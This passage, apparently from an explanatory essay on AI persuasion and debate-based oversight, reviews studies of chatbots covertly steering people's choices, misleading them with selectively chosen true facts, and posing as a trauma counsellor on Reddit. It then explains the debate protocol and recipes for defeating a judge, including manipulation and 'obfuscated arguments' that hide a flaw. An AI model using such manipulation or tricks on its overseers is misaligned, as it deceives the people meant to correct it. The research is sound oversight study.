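The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. The scores are low mainly because few people suspected anything. Of the books named by those who did, 80 per cent were sponsored when the chatbot promoted openly, and 68 per cent when it hid its intent, which also led it to persuade fewer people.

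A warning and a "Sponsored" label raised the detection score to 35.1 per cent, but 55.5 per cent of people still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than without the label. Choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two investment funds, one strictly worse than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points, and its influence was just as strong when the chatbot came from a bank with a disclosed interest.

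People may also fail to notice that an adviser is bad, even after several conversations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then let them discuss five with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. Supervisors need help most on questions where nobody can tell them the answer afterwards, so they will often lack this feedback.

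People notice manipulation more easily when it is crude. The 34 participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) quickly objected to unrequested product recommendations, political steering and a chatbot that claimed to hold a professional licence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) made their manipulative chatbot subtler after a pilot with 12 people, because participants often recognised what the first version was doing. Others had only a vague suspicion, including one who described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

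In the main experiment, with 488 people, Smith and colleagues added an interface that highlighted manipulative passages, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve. People who used it moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim, a much larger effect than Salvi and colleagues got from their labels. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a likely reason is that a "Sponsored" label is only a general warning, whereas the interface showed people which passages to be careful about and why.

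Somebody still has to find the right sentence, and searching for familiar tricks may not find it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran four existing automatic manipulation detectors on conversations with 1,035 people, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Developers can't rely on users to complain, either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, and participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

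### When every statement is true

An argument can mislead without containing a false sentence, as with the meal for the child with an allergy. Most of the claims GPT-4o made in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate, even when Costello and colleagues allowed it to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. An AI can do it by picking suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two true claims side by side to imply a false third one.

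Reading an argument carefully doesn't reveal the facts it leaves out. Suppose investigators establish 100 facts about a warehouse fire, of which 80 point to an accident and 20 to arson. An AI trying to convince people it was arson presents 12 of the 20, including that the owner had raised the insurance in March and that a side door was unlocked. A fact-checker can confirm all 12 without learning about the 80 that point to an accident.

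A reader who knows that the AI chose the 12 facts should give them very little weight, because the AI could have found 12 facts pointing to arson whether or not anyone started the fire. A reader who takes them for a random sample will conclude that nearly all the evidence points to arson, because 12 facts drawn at random from these 100 would all point that way only about once in eight billion draws.

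An honest investigator who believes the fire was arson might send the same 12 facts, and the reader can't discover the other 88 by studying those 12 more closely. The reader can ask the AI for evidence on the other side, but the AI chooses that too. Selective evidence is harder to notice than a lie, which the reader can catch just by comparing a statement with the world. To notice that facts are missing, the reader needs to know roughly what a complete account would contain, and someone who knows that may not need the argument.

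### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's influence isn't visible in public life, where we should see it if AI systems can out-persuade champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending, but they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which had gained a real audience. Tadepalli adds that in many such operations, the operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

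Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives this record more weight than the experiments and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. Linch also notes that the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment were fractions of a pound, so they may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

Some of this evidence is weak, because advertisements differ from conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The 1.7 per cent figure is more informative, because it suggests how strong laboratory effects could disappear in the field. If a conversation moves the people who take part by 13 points, but only 1.7 per cent of the target group takes part, the average shift across the whole group is about 0.2 points, which is too small for a poll to detect. The effect also shrinks over time. When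 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

One field test avoided the problem of attention because its readers had come for arguments and were willing to read them. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Linch, the accounts' rate of changing minds was at the 98th percentile of human users. They also lied freely about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor.

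Tadepalli's main explanation for the missing influence is that people don't listen. That doesn't protect a judge in an oversight scheme, who has to read the argument. The fading of the effect doesn't help either, because training uses the judge's verdict at the end of the conversation, not the judge's opinion six months later. Judges are also unsure of the answer beforehand, like Costello and colleagues' participants, since nobody would need the argument if the judges were sure.

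Other differences favour the judge. The experiments mostly tested students and online participants in conversations of a few minutes, whereas a developer can pay experts, give them hours and search tools, and tell them to expect deception. Choosing judges carefully might also help, since Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade and that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. It's unclear how much protection these measures add, and the weak effect of warnings in the shopping and investment experiments is a reason not to assume that they're enough.

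### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

A judge who can't count on noticing manipulation could decide in advance to ignore how convincing the AI sounds. Zhang and colleagues have worked out a procedure for this. The judge fixes the claim and chooses a tolerable risk *δ*, say 5 per cent, of accepting it if it is false. For each check, the judge also needs an upper limit *q* on the probability that a false claim would pass, whatever the AI replies.

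The reviewer keeps a running total of evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*, and a single failed check means rejection. The reviewer accepts when the total reaches 1/*δ*, which is 20 for a 5 per cent risk, and rejects if time runs out first.

The guarantee holds because, if the claim is false, each check multiplies the total by 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise sets it to zero, so on average the total never grows. Since the total starts at 1 and can't go below zero, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This 5 per cent limit holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has said.

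If the conference schedule now has 20 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and breaks exactly one, an organiser who checks a requirement at random misses the conflict with probability 19/20, or 0.95. If the organiser keeps checking at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of missing it every time is 5.1 per cent after 58 checks (0.95⁵⁸) and 4.8 per cent after 59. The organiser therefore needs 59 random checks to be 95 per cent sure of catching the conflict, while going through the list once takes 20 checks and catches it for certain.

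Human error makes the random method look worse. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, the limit *q* rises to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *c* at 99 per cent, the organiser needs 60 passed checks. Even if the AI always supplies the right records, a sound schedule is guaranteed only a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of passing all 60, compared with 82 per cent (0.99²⁰) for one pass through the list. In Zhang and colleagues' example, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, acceptance takes 332 passed checks.

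Random checks pay when an error shows in many places.

| Share of possible checks that would expose the error | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% (one requirement in 20) | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on how long the list is. If a tenth of the entries in a table of 10,000 are wrong, 29 random checks will probably find at least one error. The same number of checks would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry in that table.

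A test can sometimes make one hidden error show in many places. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third grid, *C*. The reviewer picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, then compares *A* × (*B* × *t*) with *C* × *t*. If *C* has one wrong entry, the two results differ whenever *t* has a one in the matching position, which happens half the time. If *C* has more errors, the chance of exposing them is still at least a half. Five such checks leave at most a 3 per cent chance of missing a false claim, provided the reviewer makes no mistakes. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the five checks take about a sixty-seventh of the arithmetic of a full multiplication.

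Nobody has a comparable test for ordinary arguments. The procedure needs a claim that is definitely true or false. Random checks like the organiser's also need a complete list of requirements, written before the AI starts talking. In the warehouse case, the 12 facts about arson would pass every accuracy check, and the reviewer has no list from which to draw the missing 88. An overseer can sometimes avoid this problem by asking for work in a form that has such a list, such as a schedule or a set of accounts. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can do the checks reliably.

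In one simulation, an AI answered difficult multiple-choice questions. A weaker AI asked it probing questions, with no prescribed checks to follow, and then accepted or rejected each answer. On 198 science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without any revision and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder test, with the reviewer accepting 74 per cent of the correct answers, but also 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

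## The 2018 proposal: two AIs argue and a person judges

Someone who hears 12 of the 100 facts about a warehouse fire from one AI has no way of knowing about the other 88. Debate adds a second AI that gains by bringing them up. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can neither produce nor check without help.

People can teach an AI some tasks, such as picking up a block, by demonstrating them. They can't demonstrate how a robot should do a backflip, but they can see whether it has done one. To judge harder work, such as a long technical plan, they may need a second AI to point out the flaws, and more help to judge whether those flaws are real. A debate lets the AI systems argue back and forth about the flaws until they reach a question a person can judge.

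### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Alice and Bob receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The judge might be told to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Only one debater can win, which makes the game zero-sum and gives each debater a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but then Alice and Bob could agree on a falsehood and both be rewarded.

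Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so they can give the same answer and neither has to lie. Human debating competitions penalise a team for leaving an argument unanswered, but here Bob can win by exposing one flaw and ignoring everything else Alice said.

Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong, and the model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master the board game Go. Because people's time is limited, a separate model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate, in the hope that the model has learned to give answers it could defend.

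### From Alaska to a passport

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can look up how long the service takes and compare that with the departure date. If the passport would arrive in time and Alice has no further objection, Bob wins.

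The debate leaves out almost everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and replies as a tree. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which is far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence if both debaters choose their best available reply at every turn, because a debater who loses with the best reply would have lost with any other. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

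Go works the same way. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask the first for a reply, and so on to the end of the game. The novice then only has to count the score.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

The proposal depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who doesn't, and training will favour honesty.

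Under this assumption, the judge only has to check the single point that the opponent disputes, instead of the whole argument as they would without an opponent. In the example of the 100-step argument, that point is the one step the opponent names. The judge accepts everything else because Bob would have gained by objecting and didn't.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this out. Two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge couldn't see, and each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says it's a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. One pixel each is enough because Bob could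 have used his to expose any false claim about a colour, so leaving it unused amounts to agreeing. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

An opponent also helps with claims that have no short proof. If Alice wrongly says that *no* acceptable hundred exists in the dormitory example, Bob can name one and the judge can check it. If Bob doesn't name one, the judge has good evidence for Alice's claim, provided Bob would have found one if it existed.

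Honesty may also be hard to maintain in training, even if it is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because neither is lying, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

### A false count of primes

In some mathematical problems, a lie can always be exposed. One example from the 2018 paper is counting the prime numbers below some limit. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many of the seven are in each half of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice divides that half in the same way.

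| Alice's claim | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. If she had started with the true count of six, Bob would have had to dispute a true claim at every step and would have lost at the end.

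Doubling the range adds only one round. For the range below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge still only has to add up Alice's numbers and test whether one number is prime.

### What a judge with limited time can settle

Irving and colleagues generalise this to a large class of problems called PSPACE. It contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with unlimited time but memory within *n*ᵏ, the limit that P places on time.

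A board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten legal moves at each turn, has 10⁴⁰ possible games. To determine whether the first player can force a win, a computer can explore these games one at a time, storing little more than the current one. This needs little memory but could take an enormous amount of time.

A single AI can't prove that the first player can force a win just by showing the judge a game that player won, because the opponent might have played badly. A winning strategy has to cover every reply. But if both players are perfect, the first player will win a single game exactly when a win can be forced, so the judge only has to know the rules well enough to see who won.

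*V* is the judge's quick test and *q* is the question, as in the earlier notation for NP. Each extra statement lets the same kind of judge settle harder questions.

| Who makes statements | When the right answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *V*(*q*) accepts | P |
| Alice | There is an *x* for which *V*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *V*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
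| Alice and Bob alternately, for up to *n*ᵏ turns | There is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂, and so on, for which *V* accepts | PSPACE |

A judge who hears from one AI can therefore settle the problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which researchers expect to be far larger than NP.

The last row covers every problem in PSPACE because the halving trick for primes works on any computation with limited memory. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it finishes, it finishes within about 2ᵐ steps. Alice states the result and what was in memory halfway through. Bob says which half of the computation he disputes, and Alice states what was in memory at the midpoint of that half. After about *m* rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks whether the program would have taken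 it. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation could run for about 10³⁰¹ steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Without perfect play, one path no longer represents the whole tree of possible arguments. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. If both have limits, there may also be flaws that neither can find, and later trials with people showed this to be a serious problem.

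The judge in the theorem applies *V* without error. *V* is also a fixed procedure that somebody can write down, whereas people often can't say exactly how they judge an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) later treated "good human input" as a requirement separate from debate itself.

People can check some arguments they don't fully understand. Suppose Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8. The judge may not understand most of the words in the lemma, but if the debate narrows to one simple logical inference, the judge can still see whether the conclusion follows. Alice can't then move on to another lemma, because she claimed this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this example and said that only experiments could show whether people are good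 enough at such checks.

The debaters also need access to facts that nobody can fake. They can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. Randomness is also a problem even when every step is visible. Suppose Alice has to simulate 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. The whole result is extremely unlikely, but each toss is plausible, so Bob has no single step to object to. He could point to the pattern in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubted that a suitable pattern always exists and left the problem open.

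Arguments that combine a lot of weak evidence are also hard to reduce to one point. A historian might date a manuscript by its ink, spelling and handwriting, none of which is decisive alone. Alice could summarise how much weight she gives each clue and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works when the weights add up, but it may not when the clues depend on each other, as they would if the same forger had chosen the ink and the spelling.

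When a question would take too long to settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. If a debate can cover only 100 moves of a game, Alice can say that the game won't be decided by then and prove it by holding out for 100 moves against Bob's best attempts to finish. The judge has to set the standard for such claims carefully, because debate becomes useless if a debater can always win by saying that nobody can know.

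### A judge who saw a few pixels

In 2018, AI systems couldn't argue well enough in ordinary language to test this, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the whole picture. The judge, a small neural network, saw none of it at first. One player named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes until the judge had seen four or six. The players couldn't fake a pixel but could choose which ones to show. They ran 10,000 trial continuations to plan each move.

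The researchers trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels from the digits' strokes. They also tried a version that was harder for the honest player, in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar not committed | Honest player's wins, liar committed |
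|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The usually quoted figures, which come from the version with a committed liar, overstate how much the choice of pixels helped. With random pixels the judge had to pick from ten digits, but with a committed liar only from two, although the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each picture and counted it as a loss if any of them worked. The uncommitted version is a closer comparison because the judge again picked from all ten digits. In that version, debate raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 15 with six. Committing to a claim in advance made a bigger difference, which supports the rule that a debater can't switch answers, for example from Alaska to Hawaii.

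The experiment didn't include an honest player choosing pixels alone, so it doesn't show how much the judge gained from hearing both sides. It also tested only whether informed players can help an uninformed judge. Both players could see the digit, so neither had to search for a flaw.

The lies that worked were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has empty space, so the honest player could have refuted the lie by revealing an empty pixel, but the rules let players reveal only stroke pixels. As with the selective evidence about the warehouse fire, the judge was misled by something missing, but this time an honest opponent knew what was missing and could not show it.

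### How much of a debate the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem limits the judge's time, but the reading it allows could still be far too much for a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) works out how little the judge needs to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debate and the original input together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

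The method works on a circuit, which is a computation broken down into gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit's final output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, then only its value and its two inputs. If Alice writes 1 for the final gate, Bob can point to that instead.

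If Alice's result is false, she must have made a mistake somewhere, so Bob can always name a faulty gate, which he can't do if she's right. Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, rounded up, and checking it takes three more, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, that is 23 bits. Without Bob, a judge who checked gates at random would need about three million checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a single faulty one.

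The same trick applies to the judge's own work. In any debate that a quick test *V* can decide, Alice can write out the steps of *V* and Bob can name one that's wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits, but that is the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. The method would take 43 if the number of gates in the circuit for *V* were the square of the input's length.

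These results also assume unlimited debaters and a judge who never misreads. Suppose a person misreads each bit 1 per cent of the time, at random. The chance of reading all 23 correctly is 0.99²³, or about 79 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, it falls to 31 per cent. The mistakes mostly help a liar. A judge who misreads the gate's number will probably look at a sound gate, find nothing wrong and rule for Alice, even if she is lying. At a 1 per cent error rate, an honest Alice still wins at least 97 per cent of the time, but a lying Alice wins about one time in five.

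Random misreadings are easy to fix by repetition. If the person who misreads 5 per cent of bits reads each bit five times and takes the majority result, the chance of getting all 23 right rises to about 97 per cent. This takes 115 readings.

Consistent mistakes are much harder to deal with, as in the 100-step example. In an ordinary argument, the judge's last three bits become a question such as "does this sentence follow from those two?" If the judge always accepts that one thing caused another when the two rose together, Alice can make that inference her only false step and win even after Bob explains the mistake. Reading so little makes this worse, because the whole verdict rests on one step that the debaters choose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model whose workings nobody understands, or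 when the question depends on human values.

### If the debaters can manipulate the judge

One objection is that debate trains AI systems to convince people, and a powerful enough system might do that without being right. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that an AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. If Alice can do this to the judge, finding the flaw in her argument won't help Bob, because the judge may no longer be able to weigh what he says. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, but point out that systems trained in other ways also learn to fool whatever rewards them.

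"AI safety via debate" gives two replies to the concern that a debater could manipulate the judge. The first is that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to take control of a person, so debates should consist of short statements. The second is that if one debater, Alice, needs several statements, her opponent, Bob, can win by telling the judge what she is doing.

The persuasion experiments give the first reply some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and pace of coached elite debaters, it lost its lead over them. But it still changed people's minds about as much as they did, so short messages reduce the danger without removing it. Bob's warning would have to be specific, since general warnings and labels did little in the shopping and investment experiments, and it would have to come while the judge can still act on it.

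Irving and colleagues also expected early attempts at manipulation to be detectable. For example, a debater that learned how to trick the judge might start winning whenever it spoke first. They conceded that this wouldn't catch an AI that waited until its first attempt was certain to succeed. They hoped trained debaters wouldn't try to manipulate anyone, but noted that a scheme that is safe only because no debater tries manipulation would probably not remain safe if the debaters' behaviour suddenly changed.

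The comparison with Go is weakest when it comes to the judge. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Irving explained that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon becomes a bad Go player, because it learns tricks that work on that opponent and fail against a good one. Self-play avoids this by making the opponent improve too. But the judge in a debate doesn't improve in the same way, so debaters can learn tricks that flatter or mislead the judge, which is impossible with Go's scoring rules.

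In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (2026), published by the LessWrong user gustaf, Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superintelligent AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

But Irving said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that no oversight method now in use is certain to work at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would work, even in a simplified model where the AI has superhuman intuition but limited computing power. Irving also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. Even the holiday example takes four statements, and a debate about the primes below a million takes 20 rounds.

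## The 2019–2020 debate trials and flaws that nobody can locate

In 2019 AI systems couldn't argue well enough in ordinary language to test debate, so a team at OpenAI tried it with people in every role. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran the trials, at first with Irving and others. People who understood physics debated in front of a judge who didn't. The team reasoned that if laypeople can't get honest answers from human experts, they will probably struggle to get them from AI systems that know more than any expert.

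### Physics puzzles for lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one by any means available.

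In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes reading a debate. The team mostly tested the rules on itself and changed them after each failure, so the trials produced a list of weaknesses and remedies instead of an accuracy figure.

The first debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, with few other rules. The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and many of them rushed. The debates still failed when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with a new question to take control of the conversation.

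The team therefore structured the debates in rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote a few short claims and objected to each other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This works like the prime-counting example, where Alice and Bob kept dividing the range until they disagreed about one number.

A dishonest debater could still stall by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by deducting a few points from a debater for choosing the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is will earn the points back by reaching it, while a dishonest one who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

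By August 2020 the rules were good enough for the team to invite outsiders to attack them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters. Judges now had five minutes for the final round. They also had to pass a screening test by getting five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

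### One word with two meanings

Dividing a debate into small pieces gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, because a word could change meaning from one piece to the next. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, for example, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone takes up more room under the water once the air has gone, but it only fills the space the bubble took up before, so nothing spills. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more than before, but they don't. The argument depends on the first meaning for one step and the second for the next. When the honest debater challenged either step, the dishonest one claimed to have meant whichever meaning made that step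 true. The judge concentrated on the last round and easily missed the switch, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain it.

The remedy was cross-examination. Suppose Alice is dishonest and Bob is honest. The system saves a copy of Alice when she writes the sentence, before she knows which step Bob will attack. Bob can then ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

- If the copy answers that it means only the ice, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
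- If it answers that it means the ice and the air, Bob attacks the claim that displacement increases.
- If it gives different answers when he asks several times, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Developers can save a copy of an AI model, but the trials used human debaters and could only approximate this. In one version, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed sentence answered for the debater. In another, the debaters went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which works only if both act in good faith.

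Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. With perfect debaters, it extends the questions a judge can settle from the class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, in which the proof of a yes answer can be exponentially long.

### Misleading truths and uncertain ones

A dishonest debater could also make only true claims and let the judge draw a false conclusion from them. In the warehouse fire example, Alice could list her 12 true facts that point to arson, and Bob would have to choose one of them to dispute. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a fix that added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had claimed in that round. Bob could then accept all 12 facts and dispute whether they support arson.

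Some disputes were about what it means for a claim to be true. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so people can argue indefinitely over whether the sentence is false or meaningless. The team stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked them which of two answers to a question was better.

Uncertain claims needed a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. Bob says so, but Alice says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, Alice wins 98 times out of 100 by overstating her confidence. The remedy was to score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In the 98 cases where the claim is true, Alice scores about 0.02 points more than Bob each time, or 2 points in all. In the two cases where it is false,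 Bob scores ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, more than Alice each time. That is about 10.6 points in all, so he finishes about 8.6 points ahead.

### Two pipes

One trick survived every change to the rules. An early example came from a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther than the other. Barnes was playing both sides and was fairly sure that, without friction, both must squirt equally far. Otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side nevertheless had a plausible argument:

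1. Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower. This is Bernoulli's principle, and it holds when there is no friction.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. One pipe therefore squirts farther.

When playing the honest side, Barnes knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step contained the mistake. It is probably in the third step, because the water in the high-pressure pipe is also moving more slowly, and the two effects cancel by the time the water comes out. Bob can't use this explanation unless he thinks of it, though anyone who knows some physics could then check it in a few minutes, just as anyone could confirm the flaw in Kempe's proof once Heawood had drawn his map.

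The argument about the pipes is short, and another physicist might have found the mistake straight away. But by December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that for every physics question they had been studying, they could argue for the wrong answer in a way that made the flaw in the argument hard to find without examining every step.

They called these obfuscated arguments, meaning long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the faulty step. Both debaters know the conclusion is false. Because Alice doesn't know which step is wrong, she can sincerely say that any single step is probably true, so questioning a copy of her doesn't reveal the error.

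### How to build an argument with a flaw you can't find

Alice doesn't need to be cleverer than Bob to do this. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Let *F* be the false conclusion she has to defend, and let *A* be a statement that both debaters think has a 50 per cent chance of being true. Alice makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- *A* implies *F*.

In formal logic, "*A* implies *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of Alice's claims must be false. If *A* is true, the false claim is "*A* implies *F*", and otherwise it's *A* itself. Bob knows this, but he has to guess which claim to challenge.

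Suppose Bob challenges the first. Alice picks another uncertain statement, *B*, and supports *A* with two new claims: "*B* implies *A*", and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true". If *A* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on *B*. If *A* is true, both are true, so Bob has guessed wrong and is searching a part of the argument that contains no mistakes.

Each round doubles the number of steps in the full argument, but only one of them is ever false.

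| Rounds | Steps in the full argument | Bob's chance of reaching the false step by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Alice only has to think of one new statement per round. When the debate is in ordinary language, the statement also has to be relevant and sound like something an honest debater would say, which takes practice.

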